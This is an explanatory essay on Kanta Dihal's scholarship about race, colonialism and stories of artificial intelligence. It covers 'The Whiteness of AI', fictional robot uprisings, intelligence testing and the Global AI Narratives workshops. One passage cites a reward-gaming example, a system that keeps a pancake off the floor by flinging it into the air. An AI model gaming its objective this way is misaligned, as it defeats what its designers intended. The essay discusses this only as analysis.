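# Kanta Dihal on race, colonialism and stories about artificial intelligence

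## Kanta Dihal and the Decolonising AI project

Kanta Dihal is a scholar of literature and science communication at Imperial College London. She studies the stories people tell about intelligent machines and what those stories have inherited from European colonialism. Her best-known publication is a 2020 paper, written with the philosopher Stephen Cave, on why robots, voice assistants and fictional machines so often look or sound White. From 2017 to 2023 she worked at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which Cave directs. She led the Global AI Narratives and Decolonising AI projects there.

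This research is about AI narratives, meaning any portrayals of life with intelligent machines, fictional or not. Examples include a Terminator film, a newspaper article about robots taking jobs, and a government strategy's description of the hospital of the future.

In *Break the Digital Monoculture*, an interview with Digital Earth, Dihal traces her path to AI back to 2008, when she was studying literature at Leiden University in the Netherlands. She concentrated on postcolonialism, the study of what colonial rule left behind in the cultures of rulers and ruled. According to her Imperial College London profile, she then wrote a master's dissertation on science books for children and, from 2014 to 2018, did a doctorate at Oxford on how writers explain conflicting interpretations of quantum physics to adults and children. Physicists agree on the equations of quantum theory but not on what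 they mean, so anyone who explains the subject to outsiders has to choose an interpretation or admit that there are several. Dihal told Digital Earth that AI let her "bring everything together". She could now ask how stories about a difficult science affect former colonies differently from other countries.

### Three projects at Cambridge

The Leverhulme Centre and the Royal Society, the United Kingdom's national academy of sciences, launched the first project, AI Narratives, in 2017 to examine the stories that dominate in the English-speaking West, chiefly the United States and Britain. The Royal Society's *AI narratives* describes the project's four workshops, where participants discussed which stories are most common and where they come from, how public discussion of earlier technologies had developed, whether stories influence the making of AI, and what researchers and communicators should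 do about it. Cave, Dihal and the literary scholar Sarah Dillon then worked on a Royal Society report, published in December 2018. A centre grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, paid for their work on it. They also edited a book, *AI Narratives*, which Oxford University Press published in 2020.

*Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), the Royal Society's announcement of the report, contrasted the aggressive machines of Western fiction with Doraemon, the friendly robot cat of Japanese comics and cartoons. It called for more varied portrayals to help secure public confidence in the technology. Dihal's later work has a different purpose, and allows that people may decide they do not want the technology at all.

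Global AI Narratives took the same questions beyond the English-speaking countries. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's record of the main grant, *Global AI Narratives*, lists Dihal as director and $229,960 in funding from December 2018 to July 2021. The AI company DeepMind shared the cost, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Dihal's research page at Imperial College London gives the project's end date as 2022. The plan was for ten regional workshops, a report from each for policymakers and the media, and an academic collection, which was published in 2023 as *Imagining AI*.

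The Leverhulme Centre's overview of its programme on AI, narratives and justice lists Decolonising AI among projects still "in development", and an author biography at The Conversation calls Dihal the project's "Project Development Lead". The project page names no funder and no start or end date. It lists a Race and Technology Reading Group and two papers. These are Cave's *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), which connects the history of intelligence testing, eugenics and colonialism with the ethics of AI, and Cave and Dihal's *The Whiteness of AI* (2020). Decolonising AI therefore looks more like a name for one line of work, which drew on the Centre's existing people and money, than a funded project with a timetable. When asked in 2021 what she led, Dihal gave both project names together, as "'Global AI narratives' or 'Decolonizing AI'".

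The funding statement of *The Whiteness of AI* supports this. The Leverhulme Trust funded both authors, and Dihal had further grants from the Templeton foundation and from DeepMind Ethics & Society, DeepMind's unit for research on the social effects of AI. Google owns DeepMind, but the Centre still criticised Google by name, using one of its products as the first example of racial bias on the Decolonising AI page.

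### Two accounts of decolonising AI

On that page the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence describes a vicious cycle. Most developers come from a narrow section of society, and they build their values and interests into their systems while leaving out those of others. The systems learn from data about people, and the data reflect existing inequalities. The finished products then reinforce the inequalities that shaped them. The Centre gives the example of Google's photo-tagging function, which labelled some Black people as gorillas. Google "solved" this by removing the word "gorilla" from the list of tags.

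In this description, only the project's name refers to colonies or empires. A technology company could agree with all of it and respond by running a recruitment drive and improving its dataset.

Dihal gives a different account in *Decolonising AI Narratives with Kanta Dihal*, a 2021 episode of The Good Robot, a podcast on feminism and technology. She argues that for more than a century, a small group, mostly White men in North America and Britain, has written most of the influential stories about AI. Companies in the same countries now export the technology and these stories to the rest of the world, with the assurance that what is good for the sender must be good for everyone. People elsewhere may find the story imperialist and sexist and reply, in Dihal's words, "So why would I want this technology?" For her, decolonising AI means finding and removing the imperialist ways of thinking in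 the technology, which she holds nobody can do without also taking apart the stories.

This is broader than the usual meaning of decolonisation, which is the end of colonial rule. Dihal uses the usual meaning too, when she tells Digital Earth that decolonisation came to many parts of the world in the mid to late twentieth century. The broader meaning rests on the claim that colonial habits of thought outlived colonial governments. *The Whiteness of AI* describes decolonising AI more broadly still, as breaking down the systems of oppression that arose with colonialism and that AI threatens to perpetuate.

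Her clearest example is techno-solutionism, the belief that technology can solve social problems. A rich person, country or company builds something and donates it to people who could not have built or bought it themselves. Dihal told Digital Earth that the recipients come to depend on the donor and owe the donor something, even if no one says so. She traces this dependency to the colonial period. Her objection would still hold even if the developers were diverse and the data faultless, because it concerns who gives, who receives and who decides. The cycle on the project page does not cover this objection. However, a better understanding of imperial fiction would not have fixed Google's photo tags.

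The two accounts overlap if, as Cave and Dihal suggest, pictures of AI influence who wants to enter the field and whom employers consider suitable. Stories would then help sustain the cycle. Cave and Dihal present this as a likely harm but do not measure it in the paper.

Dihal told Digital Earth that decolonising AI in practice involves two steps. Scholars first show where the dominant stories come from and what consequences they have had, then bring in other ways of imagining and using the technology. A literary scholar can do both. She added on the podcast that the second step does not depend on commissioning new stories, since plenty already exist that few people in Britain or America listen to.

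Dihal also calls the project intersectional. Intersectionality is the idea that forms of oppression such as racism and sexism combine into something different from their sum. In her example, a woman of colour faces some forms of mistreatment that are specific to women of colour, rather than sexism on some occasions and racism on others. Dihal therefore has reservations about efforts in AI ethics that address only "women in tech".

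She applies the idea to the care robots of Japan and South Korea, which are popularly seen as friendly helpers for the old. In terms of gender, this story treats care, traditionally women's work, as something a machine can replace. The story also involves ethnicity. Care robots are usually justified by a shortage of carers, but the world has no shortage of people, and Dihal concludes that these countries do not consider foreigners good enough to look after their elderly. This is an inference about motives, and she offered no evidence for it on the podcast. Low pay or the difficulty of learning the language could also keep foreign carers away. Still, a researcher who looked only at gender would not have thought to ask why foreigners are not filling the shortage.

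### "The Whiteness of AI"

The 2020 paper depends on two further terms. The first, racialisation, is the process by which a person or a machine comes to be seen as belonging to a race. Cave and Dihal cite an experiment that shows how easily this happens. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues recoloured photographs of Nao, a small humanoid robot, to match the skin tones of Black and White people, and asked participants to state its race. Between 53 and 70 per cent chose the race that matched the colour, and only 7 to 20 per cent chose "does not apply".

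The White racial frame is the sociologist Joe Feagin's term for a shared outlook that treats White people as the norm and credits them with intelligence and authority. The internet scholar Safiya Noble showed, for example, that for years image searches for "doctor" or "engineer" returned pictures of White men. In the paper, Cave and Dihal write "White" for the ethnicity and "white" for the colour, to distinguish a robot with European features from one that is merely made of white plastic.

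Cave and Dihal collect four kinds of evidence that AI is mostly portrayed as White. Humanoid robots such as Nao, Pepper and Sophia have white casings or European features. Chatbots and voice assistants tend to use the English of the White middle class; a member of the team working on speech recognition for Apple's Siri recalled asking about African American English and hearing from the boss that Apple products were "for the premium market". Stock images show white robots and White hands. In film and television, White actors play or voice nearly all the famous machines, from Maria in *Metropolis* to HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Ava in *Ex Machina*. Cave and Dihal consider three explanations. The first, which they accept in part, is that mostly White designers and writers take Whiteness as the default and do not notice it. But they point out that the same film and comics industries have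 often given aliens the features of other races. Ming the Merciless, the villain of *Flash Gordon*, for example, is an East Asian caricature. The second explanation is that people imagine AI as intelligent, professional and powerful, and in the White racial frame those qualities belong to White people. The third is that women of colour do a disproportionate share of the work that gives wealthier people their leisure, and a White machine that took over this work would allow a White utopia with no people of colour, even as servants.

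The evidence varies in strength. The experiments on racialised robots are controlled, quantitative studies. The film examples are a selection, and Cave and Dihal mention exceptions, such as the mixed casts of androids in the series *Westworld* and *Humans*. For stock images, they ran two Google searches on a single day in April 2020, using an anonymous browser so that their search histories would not affect the results. The search for "artificial intelligence" produced only four pictures that they could interpret racially, two of human hands and two of robots. Few people who have looked for a picture of AI will doubt the general pattern. The explanations are less certain, because a count of White robots cannot show why designers made them White. Cave and Dihal describe their methods as qualitative and say that all three interpretations need further investigation.

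According to Dihal's *Publications* page, the paper had 10,000 reads in its first month, was covered by more than 100 media outlets and became the most successful article in the history of the journal, *Philosophy & Technology*. It also drew critical replies, which Cave and Dihal answered in 2021.

### Work since 2023

Dihal moved to Imperial in March 2023, where she is now an associate professor and directs the master's course in science communication. She has continued to write and speak on race and AI. In November 2023 she gave a keynote on decolonising AI narratives for Germany's federal agency for civic education. She published two book chapters in 2024: "Whiteness in Digital Technology", with Cave and Kerry McInerney, in a handbook of critical Whiteness studies, and "Good Technology Needs Good Stories", in a collection that grew out of the Good Robot podcast. She is also turning her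 doctoral thesis into a book, *Stories in Superposition*.

In April 2025 Dihal and Cave lectured together at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, where a 1956 summer workshop gave artificial intelligence its name. According to the abstract, Dihal spoke about the belief, widespread in the Christian West since the Enlightenment, that technology could build a new Eden. People who held this belief came to see technological progress as the mark of humanity, an idea she calls technogenesis, and treated peoples with less technology as inferior and fit for colonial exploitation. In the 2021 podcast she had found "a lot of value" in technogenesis, which she described at the time as the idea that humans have evolved together with their tools. By 2025 she was asking what Europeans had used the idea to justify. Cave's lecture traced how the concept of intelligence helped to rank people by race, gender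 and class.

The lectures correspond to the two halves of a book. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence announced in its profile of Dihal that she and Cave were planning a monograph titled *AI: A Mythology*, and a joint book on the origin myths of AI was out by March 2026. Cave says in The Good Robot's *The Mythology of AI with Stephen Cave* that the book is short, free to download and published by Cambridge University Press. It is probably the planned monograph, though perhaps under a different title. The title is unclear because the book is called by the name of the 2023 collection in the podcast's introduction, apparently by mistake, and is missing from Dihal's own list of publications.

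Cave and Dihal now prefer "mythology" to "narratives", because a mythology is a large and often contradictory body of stories about how the world is and how it should be. Cave points out that the field's founders could have called it cybernetics or automata studies. He thinks "artificial intelligence" caught on because both words already carried a mythology of great power, which European colonists and the eugenicists who promoted intelligence tests had helped build.

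## How Dihal traces race and empire in English-language stories about AI

According to Dihal, Western companies export AI together with stories written by a small group of mostly White men. She told Digital Earth that fiction matters more for AI than for most sciences because few others have such a strong history of storytelling. Long before anyone could buy an intelligent machine, people had learned from novels and films what one looks like, what it should do and whom it should serve. Someone in Nairobi or Jakarta who buys the AI therefore also receives other people's idea of the future, which may not include anyone like the buyer.

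This argument depends on people's expectations really coming from the stories and affecting what companies build and sell, not on any particular author having been a racist. Dihal was still making it in her November 2023 keynote. Her position had probably changed little since 2021, because the German agency's event page, bpb's *On Decolonizing AI Narratives* (2023), repeats much of the description of her podcast episode from that year.

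Such stories began long before the British and American authors. Dihal's earliest example is the *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus makes artificial women to help in his forge. In Greek myth he also makes Talos, a bronze giant who patrols Crete and throws boulders at pirates. Dihal calls Talos the first killer robot. She sees the same figures in the film *Her* and in the Terminator. She and Cave sort the stories by four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope to live for ever, but fear that they would stop being human. They want machines to do all the work, but fear having no purpose. They want artificial friends and lovers, but fear that humans will no longer need each other. They also want powerful machines to protect them, but fear that the machines will take over.

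If these stories have hardly changed since Homer, modern European colonialism cannot have produced them. Cave has a partial answer, which is that people have told stories about intelligent machines for at least 3,000 years, but most of the mythology of AI took shape in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and reflects the values of that time, as he told The Good Robot. On this view, empire changed what old plots meant. But the Greeks also kept slaves, and Dihal sees slavery as the closest connection between the old stories and the new ones.

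### Servants with minds

Dihal's chapter *Enslaved Minds*, published in *AI Narratives* in 2020, begins with the hope for a life of ease. Throughout history, those who achieved such a life did so by making an exploited underclass work for them. Machines such as steam engines later took over the worst of the manual labour, and nobody had to consider whether they had rights. AI is different because people want it to do mental work. A machine that can do this might have a mind, which might give it a claim to freedom. In a lecture for Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education, Dihal described this as a contradiction, because the qualities that would let machines fulfil our hopes would also let them choose not to.

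Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first staged in 1921, is the earliest of the chapter's three cases. It introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. Čapek's robots are made of artificial flesh and look so human that Helena, a visitor to the factory, mistakes the scientists for robots, as Issues in Science and Technology notes. Their designer left out everything a worker does not need, including pain. But a robot that feels no pain will put its hand into a machine and break a finger, so one of the scientists wants to add pain to protect the company's property. Later, he secretly makes some robots more like people at the request of Helena, who hopes they will then understand humans and stop hating them. Instead, the altered robots lead a revolt that kills every human except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

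Pain would make the robots more careful workers, but it would also give them something to complain about. If the factory went back to robots that feel nothing, those robots would break their fingers again. Čapek's managers want a worker who notices danger, solves problems and needs little supervision, but never wonders why it works for them.

In Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* (1982), replicants are artificial humans who labour in colonies beyond Earth. Their manufacturer limits their lives to four years as a safety device, in case they develop emotions of their own. A few escape to Earth to ask for longer lives. The policeman who hunts them is in effect a slave catcher, as Everything Is Horrible's *Revolt Against the Robot Revolution* points out.

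Jo Walton's *Thessaly* novels approach slavery through philosophy. The goddess Athene gathers people from across history to build the city described in Plato's *Republic*, and brings robots from the future to do the heavy work. The citizens treat the robots as tools until Socrates starts asking them questions and discovers that some can answer. Costero-Quiroga and Díaz Bourgeal, in *Women philosophers and enslaved robots*, connect these robots with women, whose work also goes unseen and undervalued. In Equitable Growth's *Glosses on Jo Walton’s Plato Fanfic and Robots*, John Holbo asks why Athene needs robots, and the economist Brad DeLong replies with Aristotle's argument that nobody can live well without necessities, so someone has to produce them. Aristotle added that masters would need no slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves, and Walton explores whether tools that could work by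 themselves would object to the work.

Slaveholders faced the same contradiction. They relied on the skill and judgment of people the law treated as property, and they feared revolt. Davidson, in *Humanizing Machines and Dehumanizing Humans*, explains how Dihal finds this pattern in stories about AI. The machines are tools, and so less than human, but they are also stronger and cleverer than their owners, who depend on them and fear that they will join together and rebel. Engineers borrowed the vocabulary of slavery, calling one device the "master" and the device it controls the "slave". In a passage quoted in Henrickson's (2020) review of the book, Dihal concludes that stories of AI uprisings reflect "much older accounts of intelligent people being used as tools" rather than the technology itself.

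This is a claim about where the stories come from, and the three cases support it well. Dihal also makes a moral claim, that intelligent machines might be justified in rebelling just as human slaves were. The comparison is weaker here, because enslaved people had lives and wishes of their own before anyone enslaved them, whereas a manufacturer might build a machine that wants to serve. Stories in which every mind longs for freedom leave out the hard question of whether that would be better or worse. A machine also doesn't need to resent its makers to escape their control. Another chapter of *AI Narratives*, by Gabriel Recchia, describes a system that is supposed to keep a pancake off the floor and does so by throwing the pancake to keep it in the air as long as possible.

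### Tests for people and tests for machines

Cave explains the fear of an uprising differently. Aristotle held that people with more reason should rule and that a person who lacks it is "a slave by nature". Europeans revived the argument to justify colonial conquest. According to Cave, people who have long defended their power by claiming superior intelligence have a particular reason to fear a more intelligent machine. In his account, they fear being outranked by a machine that resembles the coloniser, while in Dihal's the fear is of revenge by a machine that resembles the slave. A single film can play on both fears.

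The word "intelligence" became important surprisingly late. Earlier philosophers usually wrote about the mind or the faculty of reason, which they assumed everyone had. Intelligence comes in degrees, so it can be used to rank people. In 1869 the English scientist Francis Galton set out to show that mental ability was hereditary, and he later coined the word "eugenics" for the project of breeding better humans. The French psychologist Alfred Binet produced the first modern intelligence test in 1905 for a more modest purpose, to find children who needed special education.

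American psychologists in the eugenics movement used Binet's test to rank people. During the First World War they tested 1.75 million army recruits. One of the psychologists, Carl Brigham, used the results to place what he called the Nordic race at the top and Black Americans at the bottom. Brigham then created the SAT, the American college admission test. Cave writes that its purpose was to keep the Ivy League universities mostly White at a time of growing immigration. Brigham later admitted that his racial analysis was baseless.

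In the Digital Earth interview, Dihal attributes this history to the wrong test. She calls the LSAT the American university admissions test and says its developers wanted to keep universities White, but the LSAT is the admission test for law schools, and Brigham's test was the SAT. The error doesn't affect her argument, because what she says about the LSAT matches what Cave says about the SAT.

Dihal argues that researchers chose to measure machine intelligence by the hobbies of wealthy men, such as chess, complex board games and quizzes. She says they saw no relevance in care work and social skill, which people thought of as feminine, so building a machine cleverer than a human meant building one cleverer than a White man. Cave's paper does not make this claim about benchmarks, and it describes its own links between the history and AI only as something that "might" be happening.

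Programmers have a simpler reason to choose chess, since its rules are fixed and anyone can see who won. The most famous early proposal for testing a machine, made by Alan Turing in 1950, was a conversation. GPT-4 offers more direct evidence that tests for people became tests for machines. When OpenAI released the language model in 2023, it published the model's scores on the SAT and the LSAT. OpenAI may have done so only because readers know what a good score is, but that familiarity is a result of the history that Cave describes.

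### Gifts and carers

Dihal's warning about techno-solutionism is that donated technology leaves the recipient dependent and in debt. This is truer of some gifts than others. If only the donor can repair the system or switch it off, the recipient has to stay on good terms with the donor. A country with the source code and its own engineers is much less dependent.

Dihal objects to how people develop technology, not to technology itself. Asked by The Good Robot for an example of good technology, she chose medicine, citing the number of infant deaths it can now prevent. But she objects that researchers experiment on some groups, or test a treatment only on men, and that improvements often come only after the people harmed have resisted.

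Dihal reads care robots in Japan and South Korea as substitutes for foreign carers whom those countries do not want, which fits the argument of *Enslaved Minds*. The robot provides the labour of an underclass without the people, who might ask for higher wages or bring their families. A researcher could test her inference about these countries' motives by comparing what officials said when they funded care robots with what they said about visas for carers.

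### A century of AI scientists on film

Most of this evidence comes from close reading of selected works. In *Who Makes AI?* (2023), Cave, Dihal and colleagues instead counted films. They listed 1,413 that had earned a lot of money or won prizes between 1920 and 2020. Of these, 142 featured AI, and 86 of those showed or referred to someone who made it. The researchers recorded each maker's gender and workplace, and whether the film presented the maker as a genius.

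The researchers counted 116 makers, of whom nine, or 8 per cent, were female. The total includes nine corporations led by men, ten male robots, aliens, animals or AIs, and an emoji who runs a company. Counting only humans leaves 88 men and seven women, which lowers the female share slightly, to 7 per cent. The earliest woman in the sample is Frau Farbissina in the 1997 comedy *Austin Powers*. The films presented 38 of the makers as geniuses, all but one of them male. The researchers judged half of the nine female makers to be subordinate to a man.

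Cave and colleagues point out that men make up an even larger share of the AI scientists in the films than of the real AI workforce, which is 78 per cent men. The comparison is not quite fair, because the films span a century while the workforce figure is recent, and the field had no name until the 1950s. Comparing the workforce with films from the last ten years of the sample would be more informative.

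The report gives no figures for race, so readers cannot learn how many of the 88 men were White. It does say, citing Cave's history, that White men shaped the idea of genius, and its cover shows Shuri, the young Black scientist from Marvel's *Avengers: Infinity War*. The study supports Dihal's claim that the stories are narrow in terms of gender, but the racial part of the claim rests on the qualitative work.

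### The objection that AI is only mathematics

Quillette's *The White of the AI*, a reply to Cave and Dihal's 2020 paper, rejects the whole approach. It holds that the essence of AI is the automation of mathematics and logic. In its strongest form, the objection is that a neural network multiplies large tables of numbers, so the same program with the same data would give the same results whatever the colour of the robots in advertisements or the race of the actors in films about AI. Much of the software is free to download, and millions of people who are not White already work in AI, many of them in India and China, so the pictures can hardly be keeping them out. On this view, anyone worried about racist AI should examine the systems rather than the pictures.

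The makeup of the workforce is a serious problem for Cave and Dihal's argument. If White robots discourage people of colour from entering the field, very large numbers have entered it anyway. The effect could still matter for particular groups, such as Black Americans, but then the claim needs to be about those groups.

The point about mathematics is weaker, because mathematics does not determine which problem a company works on, whose data it collects or who can refuse the product. Historians also doubt that AI has a single essence. *An introduction to the history of AI* examines why people came to group so many political and technical systems under one name. The numbers in a language model also come from human writing, which includes a century of stories about robots. None of this shows that Dihal is right, since people could make all these choices for commercial reasons without thinking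 about science fiction.

Quillette's criticism of the pictures is stronger. It counts only 39 images in the paper, several of them of the same robot, and observes that a white plastic robot need not suggest a White person any more than a white fridge does. However, it does not address the experiments in which people readily assigned a race to robots, and it accuses Cave and Dihal of leaving out *Westworld*, which they mention as an exception. The two sides disagree less about empire than they seem to. Quillette says that better weapons, not race, made conquest possible. Cave agrees that technology was the means of conquest, but adds that Europeans also used it as a justification. Quillette concedes that colonisers generally believed they were racially superior.

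### Do stories change the technology?

The best evidence that stories influence people concerns careers. Cave and colleagues cite a survey in which 63 per cent of women working in science and technology said that Dana Scully, the scientist in *The X-Files*, was a role model. Some of these women would no doubt have chosen those careers without Scully. Cave and colleagues also cite research by Lin Bian and others, who found that messages about the importance of brilliance reduced women's interest in a field. An American study cited in Cave's history found fewer women and fewer African Americans in disciplines that prize brilliance. Films full of male geniuses could plausibly have a similar effect, but this is an inference.

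The experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* named science fiction as the strongest influence on how the public sees AI, and *The Terminator* was their most common example. The interviews are evidence of what these experts think about the public, but they do not measure what the public thinks or where its ideas come from.

Cave says that many leading figures in AI openly admit that science fiction shaped them as children, and that Google has named meeting rooms after science fiction. Some wanted to be the first real Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist in Isaac Asimov's stories. So fiction has drawn people into the field and given them ambitions, but these accounts do not explain particular design decisions.

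Dihal's own example is humanoid robots such as Pepper and Sophia, whose shape she attributes to the long history of human-looking robots in stories. She calls them gimmicks that do well on YouTube, and notes that factory robots look nothing like people. This contrast suggests that stories influence a robot's design most when its job is to attract attention, and much less when it does industrial work such as welding car doors. Engineers who build humanoid robots for work can also defend the shape on practical grounds, because stairs, doors and tools are the right size for human bodies.

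Evidence on policy and funding is scarcer. In 2017 Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to the robot Sophia, which Davidson contrasts with the second-class treatment of many humans there. A government would be unlikely to do this for a machine that didn't look human, so stories about humanlike robots probably played a part. But the gesture was also good publicity, and it is weak evidence of how governments buy or regulate ordinary software. The most useful evidence on Dihal's claim about exports would come from officials and customers outside the West who had accepted or refused a system and could explain whether the story that came with it affected their decision.

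## What Dihal and colleagues found outside the English-speaking West

The Global AI Narratives project looked for stories about AI in the places that receive the West's exports. It worked through regional workshops, and by 2021 the number planned had grown from ten to eleven. The Cambridge team looked for a partner in each region. According to Al-Fanar Media, a news site that covers education in the Arab world, the team invited a mixture of science fiction specialists, artists, AI researchers, philosophers, writers and anthropologists.

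The workshops varied in format. In Cairo, participants spent a day on panels and breakout discussions. For Sub-Saharan Africa, the partner was a South African research body, and the workshop became three online sessions. The programme for the first, the Human Sciences Research Council's *African Histories and Philosophies of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), allowed less than two hours for three speakers and a respondent. One speaker, Samuel Segun, had written a doctoral thesis on an ethical theory for autonomous systems that draws on African values. Meetings like these are good for discovering stories that nobody in Cambridge had heard of, but not for learning how many people know or believe them.

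The project's main product was *Imagining AI* (2023), a 25-chapter collection edited by Cave and Dihal and arranged by region. Dihal told The Good Robot that several contributors would write in their preferred language and have their work translated. The subjects include an Italian comic about an android, the evil and funny robots of Soviet science fiction, and government policy in South Korea. Cave and Dihal wrote the chapter on America, which the book treats as one region among others. In their review, *Toward a pluralism of perspectives on AI* (2024), Ho and Hoang single out a Chinese story, Shuang Chimu's "The Rooster Prince", whose laws of robotics require robots to observe propriety, whereas Asimov's better-known laws are about harm, obedience and self-preservation.

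The coverage is uneven. Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, where nearly half the world's people live, share four chapters. China alone has four, and Europe has six.

### The Middle East and North Africa

Dihal co-wrote the study of the Middle East and North Africa (MENA), *Imagining a Future with Intelligent Machines* (Dihal, Hollanek and colleagues, 2021). It combined the discussions at the Cairo workshop on 13 October 2019 with a literature review. Three of the five authors worked at Cambridge and two at the American University in Cairo. The same five wrote the chapter "AI Oasis?" in *Imagining AI*.

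That chapter's title borrows an image from the earlier study. Dihal and colleagues use "technology desert" for the belief that the region lacks resources, innovation and ideas. They trace it to Western scholars who, after Napoleon invaded Egypt in 1798, described the region's previous five centuries as one long decline. Many people in the region came to believe this too, and workshop participants saw that as one of the biggest obstacles to telling other stories. The United Arab Emirates looks like an oasis in this desert, but its government hired Western designers for projects such as Dubai's Museum of the Future and aims much of its publicity at English speakers.

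Dihal and colleagues conclude that Western ideas of progress strongly influence the region's hopes for technology. They find this influence both in people who embrace those ideas and in people who reject them, which makes the claim hard to disprove. The history they recount also includes an exception. In the 1960s Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, turned to the Soviet Union for weapons and for money to build the Aswan Dam, and he wanted an Egyptian space agency. Egyptian film-makers had already made *A Trip to the Moon* in 1959. Some imported stories also come from outside the West. Arab television, for example, has long shown Japanese cartoons such as *Grendizer*.

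The region also has its own long tradition of imagining artificial beings, which began well before Hollywood. In "The City of Brass", one of the tales in the *1001 Nights*, a brass horseman shows travellers the way. Engineers also built automata. Three brothers in Baghdad, the Banu Musa, described nearly a hundred devices in their *Book of Ingenious Devices*, and in 1206 al-Jazari published designs that included a clock shaped like an elephant. These examples come from the Islamic Golden Age, which Dihal and colleagues date from the ninth to the fourteenth century.

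According to Dihal and colleagues, medieval storytellers in most cultures placed their ideal societies in the past. Europeans began to place them in the future at about the time they started to colonise other peoples, and came to see the colonies as stuck in the past. Dihal and colleagues therefore consider it a political act for a formerly colonised country to imagine its own future. The dates in this argument are unreliable. Its first example of a future utopia is Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516), but More's ideal society is on a distant island in his own time. Its second is Roger Bacon, a thirteenth-century friar whom they place in the sixteenth century, probably because they confused him with Francis Bacon. Utopias set in the future became common only in the late eighteenth century, which is still consistent with a link to empire, but not with one that began as early as More.

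Recent fiction includes examples of such a political act. The stories in the anthology *Iraq +100* are set a century after the American invasion of 2003, and those in *Palestine +100* a century after the Nakba, the mass displacement of Palestinians in 1948. The Egyptian television series *Al Nihaya* ("The End") takes place in 2120, when the United States has fallen apart and Arab states have won a war for Jerusalem. Its cyborg hero draws heavily on *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*, but the series tells a story that Hollywood would not. Dihal's account of export does little to explain such borrowing, because it mostly presents people outside the West as accepting or refusing what they receive.

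Artists have also made work about the rich Gulf cities. In 2012 the musician Fatima Al Qadiri and the writer Sophia Al-Maria coined the term "Gulf Futurism" for a style that mixes desert landscapes, consumerism, strict social codes and futuristic architecture. They see in the Gulf a glimpse of a rather apocalyptic future, in which the climate is damaged and technology benefits very few people.

### Start-ups, state plans and robot servants

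Dihal and colleagues advise anyone looking for local hopes to study start-ups, art projects and online communities rather than government strategies. Their examples include two Egyptian companies, Halan, which offers bookable rides in three-wheeled tuktuks, and Swvl, which runs buses that passengers book by phone. Both adapted an imported idea to the way Egyptians already travelled. They also describe a government project, Saudi Arabia's planned futuristic city of NEOM, which is supposed to run on AI. Abdulraheem al-Huwaiti was killed after protesting against his tribe's eviction from part of the site.

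NEOM shows how much harm a government can do when it imposes its picture of the future on local people. But the contrast with start-ups is too simple, because start-ups also have to please investors, who are often foreign. Swvl, the bus-booking service, listed its shares on New York's Nasdaq exchange in 2022. It is also unclear how a bus-booking service is a story about AI. Dihal and colleagues say that narratives have a less explicit influence in MENA than in the English-speaking world, so they have to look beyond novels and films. This lets them include people who never write fiction, but it also means that almost any business could count as a narrative.

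They find that people in the region often imagine robots as servants, usually female. Their main example is Ruby, a robot maid who takes orders from the leading man in a 1980s Egyptian comedy sketch. Machines with more prestige are male. A laboratory in the Emirates modelled its Arabic-speaking robot on the medieval philosopher Ibn Sina, and an Egyptian bank named its chatbot Zaki, which means "smart". Three machines are a small sample, but Western voice assistants follow a similar pattern.

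The study does not cover the ethnicity of the imagined maid. In the Gulf and Lebanon, most domestic workers are migrant women from Asia and Africa, so the question Dihal raised about care robots in Japan applies there too. But Yasmine Moataz, an anthropologist at the workshop, made a similar point about Dubai's driverless taxis, which threaten the jobs of immigrant drivers.

### One workshop and 22 countries

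Dihal and colleagues define the region as the 22 members of the Arab League. Fifteen people spoke on the workshop's four main panels, three of them from Cambridge. Of the other twelve, seven were based at least partly in Egypt, two in the United States, and one each in Lebanon, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. None was based in Iraq, Syria, Sudan or Morocco.

A few good examples are enough to refute the claim that the region is a desert of ideas, but they don't establish what most people there hope or fear. Dihal and colleagues stress how diverse the region is, yet they still say that their themes are common to most of its cultures. One workshop and a literature review can't support a claim that broad.

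Only one question at the workshop, whether a driverless car could comply with Sharia, connected Islam with AI, and nobody answered it. Dihal and colleagues also found few scholarly articles on the subject, and concluded that Islam does not feature in the region's wider discussion of AI. But this finding may reflect who attended. Academics, artists, technologists and journalists are not the people most likely to raise the subject, and a workshop of clerics might have discussed it at length. Religion does affect which science fiction people can buy. Saudi Arabia's religious police investigated *HWJN*, a bestselling novel by the workshop participant Yasser Bahjatt, for promoting witchcraft before they allowed it back into bookshops.

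### Other intelligences

Several contributors to *Imagining AI* write about race or colonialism, and their arguments sometimes differ from the editors'. Rachel Adams, who moderated the first African session, wrote a chapter on the ogbanje, which in the tradition of the Igbo people of Nigeria is a spirit child who is born, dies young and returns to the same mother. Ho and Hoang recommend the chapter for its critical look at the dominant Whiteness of AI. The ogbanje is a useful comparison because it is an intelligence in human form that nobody built or owns, so the plot in which a servant rebels against a master does not fit it.

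Adams has since moved from stories to economics and politics. *The Global Empire of AI* (2025), a University of Cape Town article that followed the launch of her book *The New Empire of AI*, says the book describes how AI entrenches new forms of empire. The article adds that AI depends on minerals, water, energy and undersea cables, which people easily forget when they picture it as a cloud. Cave and Dihal's work on the faces and voices of machines deals much less with mines and power stations.

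Jason Edward Lewis, a professor at Concordia University in Montreal, wrote the chapter "Imagining Indigenous AI". He is Cherokee, Hawaiian and Samoan, according to The Good Robot's *Jason Edward Lewis on Indigenous Work in AI* (2022). In a talk abstract, ZHdK's *Jason Edward Lewis*, he argues that AI has an epistemology problem more than an ethics problem, meaning that it rests on a mistaken idea of what knowledge is. Its builders, he says, think of the person who knows things as a selfish individual, whereas many Indigenous traditions locate knowledge in relationships among humans and between humans and other beings. In *Relation-Oriented AI*, Brown, Whaanga and Lewis object that discussions of AI ethics treat systems, materials and energy sources as separate.

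Suppose a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan. An ethicist might check whether the system treats Black and White applicants alike. On Lewis's view, the ethicist should also consider what the bank owes to the applicants' families and to the place whose river cools the data centre. This position is more radical than Dihal's, because the bank could pass every test of fairness and still be wrong about who its decision concerns. It is also harder to apply, because Indigenous peoples have many traditions, which may differ about the river, and someone has to decide whose view counts.

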